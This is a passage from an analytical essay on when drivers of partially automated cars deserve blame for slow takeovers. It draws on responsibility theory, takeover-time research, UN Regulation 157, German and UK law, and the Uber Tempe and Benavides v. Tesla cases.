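The fastest drivers' takeover times are a poor standard for blaming slower drivers. Even if someone could have saved the people in the other car, this doesn't show that the driver they met could have. Brink and Nelkin reject a similar inference about self-control. They imagine a woman so afraid of public places that she would leave home only under an imminent threat of death. They would excuse her for staying in, because being able to leave in one extreme case doesn't show that she can leave in general. What a much faster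 driver can do is even weaker evidence of what a slower driver can do. The fastest drivers also aren't always worth copying, since some brake hard before they have seen anything.

A standard based on what nearly all competent drivers could have done is closer to how the law treats people under pressure. Brink and Nelkin describe the Model Penal Code's rule on duress, which excuses someone who gave in to a threat if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted it. The rule requires ordinary courage rather than heroism, so a similar rule for takeovers would require drivers to respond only with ordinary speed.

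*The Law of Negligence*, a legal extract on the teaching site UEFAP, describes the reasonable person as so careful that very few people match him, and denies that he is an average of any kind. That high standard of care doesn't justify requiring unusually fast reactions, because people can decide to be more careful but can't decide to have faster reflexes.

This standard's main weakness is that it leaves some people out. If 99% of competent drivers can act within eight seconds, one in a hundred can't, and that person may be trying as hard as anyone. Courts accept this result. According to *Standard of care*, on the Hong Kong legal information site CLIC, defendants can't escape liability by showing that they did their best if their best was not good enough. That may be tolerable for deciding who pays for the damage, but it is harder to defend as a test of whether someone deserves blame.

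Judging the driver by what she could have done avoids this problem and fits Hart's emphasis on people's capacities at the time they acted. A Level 3 driver with a book is slower than an attentive driver because she is reading, which the system allowed. Negligence law partly recognises such differences. Ahmed (2021), in *The Standard of the Reasonable Person in Determining Negligence*, calls the standard mainly objective, with a subjective side that covers the person's attributes and circumstances.

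Without the words "the system permitted", a drunk driver could excuse her slowness by pointing out that she was drunk. The Model Penal Code similarly bars people from pleading duress if they were responsible for being under it.

Blame could depend on how quickly the individual driver was able to respond, but nobody can measure that for a single occasion, because investigators can observe only what she did. This standard also seems to penalise skill, because a rally driver who takes four seconds when she could have taken one would be to blame, while an ordinary driver who takes just as long would not.

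Some people may accept that result. Brink and Nelkin consider two ways of relating a person's competence to her situation. We could set a separate minimum for each, or let them interact, so that a more skilled driver needs less time for a fair opportunity. Björnsson's *Due Regard* (2022) offers a reason to expect no more of the rally driver than of anyone else. It suggests that people who take part in a practice must have enough skill for certain actions in certain circumstances. Enough can be less than the most someone has, so the rally driver meets the requirement if she responds as a competent driver would, unless she was holding back.

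The most defensible standard combines the last two. A driver should have as much time as nearly all competent drivers would need to take over from whatever state the system allowed them to be in. A driver who is slower through no fault of her own, for example because of an illness she didn't know about, can still have a personal excuse.

### An illustration of how drivers differ

An average takeover time doesn't show how much drivers differ, so it doesn't show how long nearly all of them need. As a hypothetical example, suppose that drivers who were allowed to look away have a mean takeover time of 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that the times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, which gives the times a long tail of slow responses.

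The logarithms then have a variance of ln(1 + (1.5/3)²), or 0.223, and a standard deviation of 0.472. Their mean is ln 3 − 0.223/2, or 0.987. The share of drivers who have not acted after *t* seconds is 1 − Φ((ln *t* − 0.987)/0.472), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

| Time since the request | Drivers who have not acted |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% |
| 5 s | 9% |
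| 8 s | 1% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |

In this illustration, the fastest 1% of drivers act within 0.9 seconds, the median driver takes 2.7 seconds, and 99% have acted by 8.1 seconds. Depending on the standard chosen, a fair warning can therefore need to be up to nine times as long.

The assumed spread is realistic. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24. In an experiment by Li and colleagues where drivers were not hurried, young drivers who were reading averaged 3.61 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.79, and older ones averaged 4.33 with a standard deviation of 1.84.

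The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' pooled data measures how much average takeover times vary between experimental conditions, so it doesn't show how much individual drivers vary. They also found that a log-normal curve fitted those averages better than a normal one, but this isn't direct evidence about individuals either. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, but a log-normal curve is only one way to describe such a tail.

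Estimates for the slowest drivers depend heavily on the assumed spread in takeover times. If the standard deviation were 1 second instead of 1.5, 99% of drivers would have acted by 6.1 seconds. If it were 2 seconds, that would rise to 10.2 seconds. The slowest drivers may take even longer than these estimates, because the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

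### Adding the manoeuvre

A fair time budget also has to include the manoeuvre, because acting after eight seconds is no use if the car hits something half a second later.

To avoid a collision, the motorway driver at 100 km/h has to start full braking at least 1.7 seconds before it would happen. A gentler manoeuvre takes longer and is given four seconds in the table, which is the buffer that kept collisions below a target rate in one experiment.

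| Drivers who have acted | Takeover time | Budget if they only brake fully | Budget with a four-second buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 3 s | 4.7 s | 7 s |
| 91% | 5 s | 6.7 s | 9 s |
| 99% | 8 s | 9.7 s | 12 s |
| 99.7% | 10 s | 11.7 s | 14 s |

Researchers have recommended budgets of seven and ten seconds. With the four-second buffer, seven seconds would be enough for only 59% of these drivers, and ten seconds for about 96%.

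Drivers who have been watching the road need less time. In Zhang and colleagues' data, takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds in Level 2 conditions and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Their model multiplies the expected time by 0.68 if we change Level 3 to Level 2 and remove the visual task, which lowers the mean in the illustration from 3 seconds to about 2.

Takeover times should also vary less. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so drivers tend to vary less in conditions where they are faster on average. If the standard deviation also falls by a third, 91% of monitoring drivers act within 3.3 seconds and 99% within 5.3. With the four-second buffer, a budget of 9.3 seconds is then enough for 99% of them.

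### Four bands of time

These figures include the time a driver needs to act, but not the time she needs to choose well. A driver who has been reading may need half a second to look up, three seconds to see which lanes the other cars are in, and about 2.1 seconds to decide, the average time people took to answer in Lu and colleagues' clip experiment. If changing lanes takes another 2.5 seconds, she needs about eight seconds in total. A driver who has been watching the traffic may already know which lanes are occupied, so she needs only about five seconds to decide and change lanes.

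The table combines these estimates into approximate bands for a driver approaching a stationary car at 100 km/h. The times run until the collision.

| What the time allows | Driver who must monitor | Driver allowed to look away |
|---|---|---|
| Too short for any useful act | Under 1 s | Under 2 s |
| Enough to brake but not to choose | 1–5 s | 2–8 s |
| Enough for most drivers to choose | 5–9 s | 8–12 s |
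| Enough for nearly all drivers | Over 9 s | Over 12 s |

The boundaries of the shortest band favor the driver. With two seconds' warning, about 27% of the drivers who were looking away would act before the collision, but typically with less than half a second left. Braking for that long reduces speed by only about 10 km/h. In the next band, a driver may brake but still be unable to prevent the crash. A driver who was looking away and takes the median 2.7 seconds to respond needs at least 4.4 seconds' warning to stop in time.

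Each band supports a different kind of direct blame. In the shortest, it is unfair to blame a driver for anything she failed to do after the warning. If she has time to brake but not to choose a response, she can fairly be blamed for doing nothing, but not for braking when steering would have been better. Liang and colleagues use the term *rush control* for cases where drivers have to respond before they understand what is happening. When the warning is long enough for most drivers to choose well, a driver who chooses badly owes an explanation, although she may have a good one. When it is long enough for nearly all drivers to cope, lack of time is a weak excuse.

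Experiments in simulators or with video clips produced the viewing and decision times, the four-second buffer, and the finding that monitoring drivers take about two thirds as long. These results may not carry over exactly to real roads. Other figures are assumptions, including the mean of 3 seconds, the shape of the curve and the 2.5-second lane change. Treating 99% as "nearly all" is a moral judgement, because it sets how many slow drivers we are willing to blame wrongly. The boundaries could easily be off by two seconds, and they would change with the car's speed and how complicated the situation is.

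For a driver who must monitor the road, the available time also has to be counted from when an attentive person could recognise the danger, which may be much later than when the obstacle comes into view. If she cannot tell that the car ahead has stopped until 4.6 seconds before the collision, she has time to brake but probably not to choose between responses, and about one in six monitoring drivers in the illustration would still brake too late to stop.

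### Responsibility and ability

Frank Flemisch and other designers of vehicles that share control with people reached a similar idea from engineering. They relate four concepts. *Ability* is having the means or skill to perceive what is happening, choose an action and carry it out. *Authority* is what someone is allowed to do. *Control* is influencing how the situation develops. *Responsibility* is a duty that designers and others assign beforehand and that someone may have to answer for afterwards.

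Their principle is that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority or their ability, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. They count time as part of ability, so a driver with one second left has less ability than one with ten. The principle therefore limits how much responsibility a carmaker can fairly give her. The clearest violation would be a car that does all the driving but leaves its occupant with all the responsibility.

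These researchers also helped to design a test vehicle that followed the principle. The automation handed over only after clear signs that the driver was ready, such as hands on the steering wheel together with some force on the wheel or a pedal. If the driver did not respond in time, the car brought itself to a safe stop. The one exception was an emergency that developed too fast for a person to handle. The automation then took over, but the driver could still override it, as the law required, so she kept authority that she could no longer use well.

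In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate the same concepts to meaningful human control and accountability. But using the principle to decide who is to blame after a crash raises several difficulties.

A rule for designers doesn't determine whether a particular driver deserves blame. Even if a car gives drivers more responsibility than they can handle, the carmaker's mistake doesn't excuse a driver who ignores a chime she had plenty of time to respond to.

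Ability also depends partly on the driver. If responsibility shrank whenever ability did, people could reduce their responsibility by getting drunk. So the principle has to refer to the ability a driver would have had if she had done what the system required, which is close to the combined standard above.

Another difficulty comes from treating responsibility as a quantity that people and machines divide between them, because moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100%. A driver who was reading at Level 2 and an engineer who hid a known fault could both be fully to blame, and sometimes nobody is. Assigning 20% of the responsibility for a crash to the driver and 80% to someone else may still suit a court dividing the costs.

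It may be fair to give some people more responsibility than others. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing responsibility*, argues that responsibility can be distributed unfairly and that giving people more resources can offset inequalities in it. A company could therefore have a reason to pay test drivers well for supervising its cars. Pay can compensate drivers for this burden, but it doesn't enable them to brake fully in 0.3 seconds, so it doesn't make it fair to blame them for failing to.

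### The driver agreed to supervise

A Level 2 driver knows, or should know, that she has to watch the road and step in. It may therefore seem that she accepted the risk of having too little time and can't complain about it afterwards.

Her agreement to watch does matter. If she reads instead, we can blame her for that decision and perhaps, by tracing, for the crash. The rule on duress similarly denies the excuse to people responsible for the pressure they are under. But if she watches as agreed and is still too slow, she has not broken the agreement.

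In one of Björnsson's examples, you have to solve a complex mathematical puzzle quickly to disarm a bomb. You concentrate as hard as you can, but you fail and people die. He thinks you may blame yourself for the failure but are arguably not morally to blame. If you had volunteered for the bomb squad, you would have a duty to train and to turn up sober, and we could blame you for neglecting it. But volunteering would not enable you to solve a puzzle that was too hard for the time you had. Similarly, agreeing to supervise a car commits a driver to paying attention and responding as soon as she reasonably can, but it does not commit her to reacting faster than people can.

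What the driver understood when she agreed also matters. Someone might honestly believe that a Level 2 car allows her to read on the motorway. She has every opportunity to put the book down, but she doesn't know she is doing anything wrong. In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) argues that Brink's theory can't explain why this kind of ignorance matters morally. If he is right, a driver with enough time and ability isn't always fully to blame. But she could be to blame for her ignorance if the car's instructions were clear.

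The drivers who hit an object on the Swedish test track are the hardest case, because they had agreed to supervise and nearly all of them were watching. If we count from when they could first see the object, they had about 11 seconds, which is enough for nearly all drivers. If we count from when it reappeared, they had about three seconds, which is enough to brake but not to choose a response. The bands would be slightly shorter at the test's lower speed, but not by enough to settle the question.

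These drivers had agreed to step in if the car didn't respond to an object in the lane, so a driver who saw the object early and did nothing failed to do what she had agreed to do. That supports some direct blame. But she hesitated largely because she expected the car to act, so her hesitation is weak evidence that she didn't care, and the blame should be mild.

### Cut-offs and degrees of blame

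Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. If twelve seconds of warning is enough to make blame fair, it is hard to believe that 11.9 seconds is not. Legislators can still choose a round number, as they do with speed limits, because people need to know the rule. Moral blame doesn't need an exact threshold, since we can blame people to different degrees.

Brink and Nelkin treat responsiveness to reasons as a matter of degree, leave the threshold for responsibility deliberately vague, and accept partial excuses. On their account, a driver with a little less time than most people need could therefore have most of an excuse instead of none.

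Brink has since tied degrees of responsibility to how difficult it was for the person to avoid doing wrong. He seems to measure that difficulty by how many of the relevant possible situations she would fail in. A rough equivalent in the illustration is the share of look-away drivers who would brake fully in time, which is 66% with a five-second budget, 92% with seven seconds and 99% with ten. A driver who failed with ten seconds would then be more responsible than one who failed with five, and no single length of warning would separate drivers who are to blame from those who are not.

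It is hard to decide which possible situations to count when judging blame. The philosopher Victor Tadros imagined a woman with a compulsive desire to steal. She has learned to resist it when she has advance warning, which is nearly always. One day the urge comes without warning, and she can't resist stealing a chocolate bar. She seems to have an excuse, even though she would have resisted in most similar situations. A driver who copes well with ten-second warnings but gets only two seconds has the same excuse. To judge the driver fairly, we have to count only situations with the same warning.

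Such a percentage also describes drivers in general, not what this one did. Björnsson's account applies to her more directly. He holds that the degree of blame depends on how bad the outcome was and how far the person fell short of what we can properly demand, to the extent that this shortfall explains the outcome. Suppose two drivers have ten seconds and both brake after nine, too late to stop. One spent the time trying to free her hand from a jammed tray table, and the other spent it finishing a chapter. Only the second fell far short of what we can properly demand, although both braked equally late.

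Björnsson also identifies one line that doesn't look arbitrary, in a comparison of people who fail to help someone in need. They range from a person who knows that this is wrong and hardly cares, to one who would have noticed the problem if she had cared enough to respond to the signs, to one who had no such signs. He finds an intuitively sharp line between the last two. A Level 3 driver who gets no takeover request and feels nothing unusual is on the innocent side of that line, however many seconds pass before the crash.

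### Whether a generous threshold excuses carelessness

Giving drivers as much time as nearly everyone needs will excuse some who could have done better. Some of the slowest 1% may simply not have hurried, so a threshold based on their times could be too lenient.

The threshold only rules out inferring blame from slowness. We can still blame a driver for something else she did, such as ignoring the chime until she had finished a text message. If she has a seven-second budget and brakes after six seconds, she has an excuse if she spent them looking at the road and working out what to do, but a much weaker one if a camera in the car shows her typing for the first four.

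A longer warning also makes lateness better evidence of carelessness. In the earlier example, one driver in ten was careless and typically took four seconds to act, while the others typically took three. The table adds two more warning lengths to that example.

| Time budget | Careful drivers among those who are too late |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 81% |
| 7 s | 45% |
| 10 s | 11% |

If we blamed every driver who took over late, we would be wrong about four times out of five with a five-second warning and about one time in nine with a ten-second warning. These figures are invented, and a different mix of drivers would change them, but a longer warning would probably still make blame more accurate whenever careless drivers are slower than careful ones. If we blame only drivers who had a longer warning, some careless drivers who had a short one will escape blame, unless other evidence shows they were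 careless.

Carmakers and regulators can also reduce carelessness instead of relying on blame after a crash. Zhang and colleagues recommend barring drivers from using handheld devices if urgent takeovers are possible. If a system clearly forbade these devices, a driver who took over late because she was holding her phone could not argue that the system allowed it. If the system did allow it, she could make that argument, and the carmaker would have to explain why its warning was too short for a driver holding a phone.

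## How much time regulators and courts allow

Regulators must decide how much warning is enough before any crash has happened, while courts judge it after one. Only the UN rules for cars that let the driver look away from the road specify a number of seconds, which is easy to misunderstand; the German and British rules give none.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on roads that have a central barrier and ban pedestrians and cyclists. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop. The UN lists 57 parties to the regulation.

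The regulation's term for a takeover request is a *transition demand*. The table shows what follows if the driver does nothing.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to stop |
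| 17 s at the earliest, from 100 km/h | Comes to a standstill |

The last row assumes that the car slows by 4 metres per second every second, the most it should normally aim for in this manoeuvre. The car travels 278 metres while it waits for the driver and another 96 metres while it stops, for a total of 374 metres. From 130 km/h, the total is 524 metres.

For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 100 km/h, that means at least 374 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling off a lorry, the regulation only requires the system to make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The driver could then have five seconds or two seconds before a collision.

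The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it stops trying to hand over and brings itself to a halt, but the driver is not guaranteed that much time. The autopilot rules for small aircraft, by contrast, assumed that the pilot would correct the failure after a few seconds.

Suppose the system detects the stationary car on the motorway with seven seconds left and asks the driver to take over. If she keeps reading, waiting ten seconds for her to respond would not help, because the collision would come first. To protect her, the system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates, and it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision becomes imminent.

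Under the regulation, a collision is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. At 100 km/h, a car reaches that point 77 metres from the stationary car, 2.8 seconds before it would hit it without slowing. The system must then brake as hard as necessary, and may swerve if appropriate. Full braking from that speed takes about 48 metres on a dry road, so a car that works as the regulation requires should stop in time even if its driver never looks up.

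This protection is weaker after a severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply or the brakes. The car may begin stopping immediately instead of waiting ten seconds, and the regulation allows it to fall short of the other requirements, but it must still aim to let the driver take over safely. The system must also check itself continuously, but this does little to prevent silent failures, because a self-check is more likely to detect a broken sensor than a stationary car that a working sensor has missed.

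### Which drivers the ten seconds are for

The regulation assumes a driver who is awake, belted and in her seat. The system must confirm that she is available from at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't, it must warn her and, within 15 seconds of the warning, ask her to take over.

In the slowest case this allows, a driver could fall asleep just after the system confirmed that she was available, and get a takeover request 45 seconds later. The car would begin to stop ten seconds after that, having travelled about 1.5 kilometres since she fell asleep. A system that detected her closed eyes could respond much sooner.

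A driver reading a book would probably pass these checks, because blinking and moving her head show that she is awake but don't show whether she knows about the van beside her. When the car issues a takeover request, its screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving, but this rule doesn't cover a book or a phone.

The regulation does more to guard against drivers who grab the wheel before they know what is happening. During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches off the system only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or a mirror. She can still override it by steering firmly, or by braking while holding the wheel. The system may also reduce or block any driver input that would itself cause an imminent collision, which could stop a hurried driver from swerving into the van.

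These checks are a better safeguard than a long warning alone, but they are easy to pass. A driver can count as attentive after one look at the road ahead, while people in the clip experiments needed about three seconds just to learn which lanes the other cars were in.

Ten seconds would give most drivers who had been looking away enough time to choose a response, but more than a few would need longer. That limit is acceptable in a rule for cars that stop themselves when the driver is slow, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a driver is to blame.

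### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). For one group of countries, the rules are a global technical regulation, which those countries write into their own law. For the other group, they are a draft UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under the same treaty as Regulation 157.

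The draft regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the treaty's parties have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect under this procedure before the end of January 2027.

The new rules don't appear to replace the ten seconds with another number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft technical regulation, describes a "safety case" approach. The manufacturer has to argue from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than meet one fixed performance standard. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, mentions no minimum warning time either. It reports that the system must verify that the person is ready before handing over control, and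 must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

Whether a driver counts as ready depends partly on where they have looked. Working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs refer to a gaze towards "the driving task relevant area" and divide this area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one of these may be enough in some situations but not in others. This approach could require a driver to check a mirror before a takeover that might involve changing lanes, a check that Regulation 157 does not require.

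Another paper proposes that manufacturers test their systems on people who resemble the expected users, not only on engineers. If they do, their evidence could be better than much published research, which relies heavily on young people and students. But the advice is in a guidance document that creates no new obligations.

A safety case could produce a fairer warning time than a single fixed number, because a driver at 130 km/h in heavy traffic needs more help than one in a slow queue. But it could also be harder for a driver to use in her defence. Under a fixed ten-second rule, she could easily show that her car began to stop after eight seconds. Under a safety case, she would need expert evidence that the manufacturer had misjudged how long people like her need to take over.

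### Level 2 systems

Regulation 157's waiting period doesn't apply to Level 2 cars. The UN has a separate regulation for Level 2 systems, which it calls *driver control assistance systems*. Under that regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the systems' support must not harm road safety or the driver's control over the vehicle.

The driver of such a car is already supposed to be ready, so she may get no more than the 4.6 seconds that an attentive driver might have in the motorway scene. The crashes on the Swedish test track suggest that defining drivers as ready in a regulation doesn't ensure that they respond in time.

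### Germany: a sufficient reserve of time

Section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended up to May 2026, requires an automated car to be able to recognise when the driver needs to take control. The car must then alert the driver with a "sufficient reserve of time" before handing over, but the Act does not specify how many seconds that is.

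Section 1b allows the driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system is driving. But she must stay alert enough to take over "without delay" in two situations:

- the system asks her to
- she recognises, or obvious circumstances mean that she must recognise, that the conditions for using the system properly no longer hold.

German civil law defines "without delay" (*unverzüglich*) as without culpable hesitation. If courts read section 1b the same way, a driver could take three seconds to check the road without breaking the rule, but not to finish reading a paragraph. This definition fits the principle of fair opportunity better than a fixed limit would, because it depends on why the driver was slow. But it would also make it harder for drivers to know in advance what the law requires.

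The second situation covers some failures in which the system issues no takeover request. If the car starts weaving or thick fog closes in, the driver can't use the lack of a request as an excuse. But if the system fails to detect a stationary car and the ride stays smooth, a driver who is allowed to read has nothing obvious to recognise, so German law seems to excuse her, as does SAE International's definition of a Level 3 user.

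The two sections also limit each other. If a driver is reading and the system prompts her to take over two seconds before a collision, she has a duty to respond at once, but the system has hardly given her a sufficient reserve of time. Her failure to prevent the crash would be poor evidence that she broke that duty.

The Act uses the same phrase in its rules for cars that need no driver on board. A *technical supervisor* has to approve unusual manoeuvres or switch the system off, and the car must alert them with a sufficient reserve of time. The phrase is flexible enough to cover both a driver and a supervisor at a desk, who may need longer because they have to study camera images. If the car reaches the limits of what it can do, it must also be able to put itself in a safe state without waiting for the supervisor.

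### The United Kingdom: immunity until the period ends

British law will tie the length of the warning to criminal liability. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a *user-in-charge* as someone who is in a position to control an approved car while its self-driving feature is engaged, but isn't controlling it. The user-in-charge generally commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. These provisions were not yet in force in the official copy of August 2024, and the government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

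After the car issues a takeover request, the user has a *transition period* in which to take control. Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives no number of seconds. It requires the government to set approval requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user can perceive the request, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it
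- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another signal when the period ends
- the car deals safely with a user who doesn't respond.

The second requirement treats preparing and acting as separate steps, so a period based only on how fast people can reach the wheel would be too short. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains the provision in similar terms, noting that someone who isn't engaged in driving is less aware of the traffic and less able to take control safely.

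Immunity normally continues after the request until the transition period ends. The table shows what the Act would mean for three drivers who crash, assuming a ten-second period.

| What the driver does | Her position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Keeps reading, and the car causes a crash after 6 s | Immune |
| Takes over after 3 s and swerves into a van | No longer the user-in-charge, so a court can judge her driving |
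| Keeps reading, and the car causes a crash after 12 s | Not immune, unless the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response |

Of the first two drivers, the one who tried to help has less protection than the one who kept reading, which looks unfair. The Act reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the crash results from something the car did before the driver took over, she stays immune unless the crash also results from her driving less well than a "careful and competent driver in the circumstances", which presumably include the fact that she was reading until three seconds earlier.

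The driver in the third row can still be immune, because the car has to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. She has to produce enough evidence to raise this issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. For the basic immunity, however, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. This could be difficult without a reliable record of when the request came.

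Even if someone loses immunity, the prosecution would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving, and the person could argue that they had too little time to take over.

### Older excuses for lack of time

Courts in common-law countries were excusing people who had to act in a hurry long before cars could drive themselves. Under the *sudden emergency doctrine*, someone facing an unexpected danger that they did not create need only act as a reasonable person would in that emergency. If they choose badly, a court doesn't compare their choice with what they could have worked out given more time.

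In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), a car cut in front of a coach in Hong Kong. The coach driver braked and swerved, and the coach skidded across the central reservation into a bus. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, held that the driver had not been negligent, because he had responded reasonably to an emergency that someone else created.

The sudden emergency doctrine has no fixed time limit. New York's highest court described it in *Rivera v. New York City Transit Authority* (1991) as covering events that leave little or no time for thought. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on it. Colorado's Supreme Court abolished the instruction in 2013, partly because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account, so a driver there can still argue that she had no time to think.

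Whether a takeover counts as a sudden emergency depends on what the driver should have expected. In *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001), a driver slid down an icy hill and through a stop sign. New York's highest court held that he couldn't rely on the sudden emergency doctrine, because he knew the weather had been bad for hours. A prosecutor or claimant could similarly argue that a Level 2 driver knows her car may miss an obstacle, since that is why she has to watch.

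That argument is weaker against a Level 3 driver. She knows a request may come but can reasonably expect it to come early enough. If the car gives her two seconds, the short warning is itself the unexpected event. In both cases, the doctrine doesn't protect a driver who helped create the emergency, for example by reading when she was supposed to be supervising.

German courts commonly allow a driver a reaction time of about 0.8 to 1 second. They can add roughly another second, the *fright second* (*Schrecksekunde*), if the danger surprised her, she had no reason to expect it, and she was not at fault for being surprised. A driver who can see children playing beside the road gets no fright second when one of them runs out. The courts also hold that someone who faces an unforeseeable danger with no time to think calmly isn't negligent merely for choosing the wrong response.

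At 100 km/h, a driver who is allowed one second to react needs 2.7 seconds' warning to stop before a stationary car, including 1.7 seconds for full braking. If she is also allowed a fright second, she needs 3.7 seconds. The Level 3 driver with the book has a predicted takeover time of 3.25 seconds, so she needs about five seconds' warning.

If she got a four-second warning, the fright second would therefore not excuse her, even though she responded as quickly as the research predicts. The allowance suits someone who was already driving and was startled. For a driver who was allowed to look away, a German court would have to rely on the requirement for a sufficient reserve of time or allow a longer reaction time.

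### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h. The job of its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was to watch the road and intervene.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

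| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–2.7 s | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.5 s | The system plans to steer around her |
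| 1.2 s | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system holds back from braking |
| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | Vasquez brakes |

Uber had programmed the one-second pause before braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system was supposed to check the danger or the operator to take over, but no alert told her that the pause had begun. When the alert sounded, she had 0.2 seconds to respond. In the takeover experiments, where people mostly knew what to expect, even the fastest group average was 0.69 seconds.

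At that speed, full braking had to start about 1.2 seconds before impact to stop the car in time, and Vasquez looked up too late for that. She took the wheel about one second after looking up and braked about 0.7 seconds after that, which is an ordinary response to a sudden hazard. Her actions after she looked up would not alone give much reason to blame her.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tempe police estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg. The NTSB identified the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

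Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She denied watching a television programme, and her lawyers said she was only listening to it while checking work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

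So no court decided how many seconds would have been enough. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so the conviction fits Agule's suggestion of blaming people for risky behaviour rather than its result. The older excuses, the sudden emergency doctrine and the fright second, would hardly have helped Vasquez, because they don't cover drivers who cause their own surprise, and she was surprised because she had looked away.

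### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

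McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective, that Tesla had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its marketing had encouraged them to rely on it. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had been speeding, had kept his foot on the accelerator and had looked away.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million as punishment. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

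The jury didn't say how much warning McGee should have had. As the driver of a Level 2 car, he had no right to wait for a warning, which is consistent with the jury assigning him the larger share of the fault. But the jury also found Tesla partly at fault, so a company can still be liable when a driver neglects his duty to supervise, if its product or marketing made the neglect more likely.

The percentages divide the victims' losses and don't measure moral blame. The jury also didn't have to decide whether a driver who was watching the road but still responded too late would have been at fault, because McGee was looking for his phone.

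## Whom the public blames when the driver had little time

Jurors bring to court their own sense of who is to blame, and neighbours and newspaper readers judge most drivers who crash, whether or not there is a trial. Researchers study these judgements by giving people short stories about crashes and asking who was responsible.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online. Each read one of five stories about Robyn, whose partially automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car encounters a situation it can't handle and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. The stories differ only in what Robyn was doing beforehand.

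| Type of distraction | What Robyn was doing |
|---|---|
| None | Supervising the car and watching the road |
| Short, deliberate | Looking for a podcast on the car's screen |
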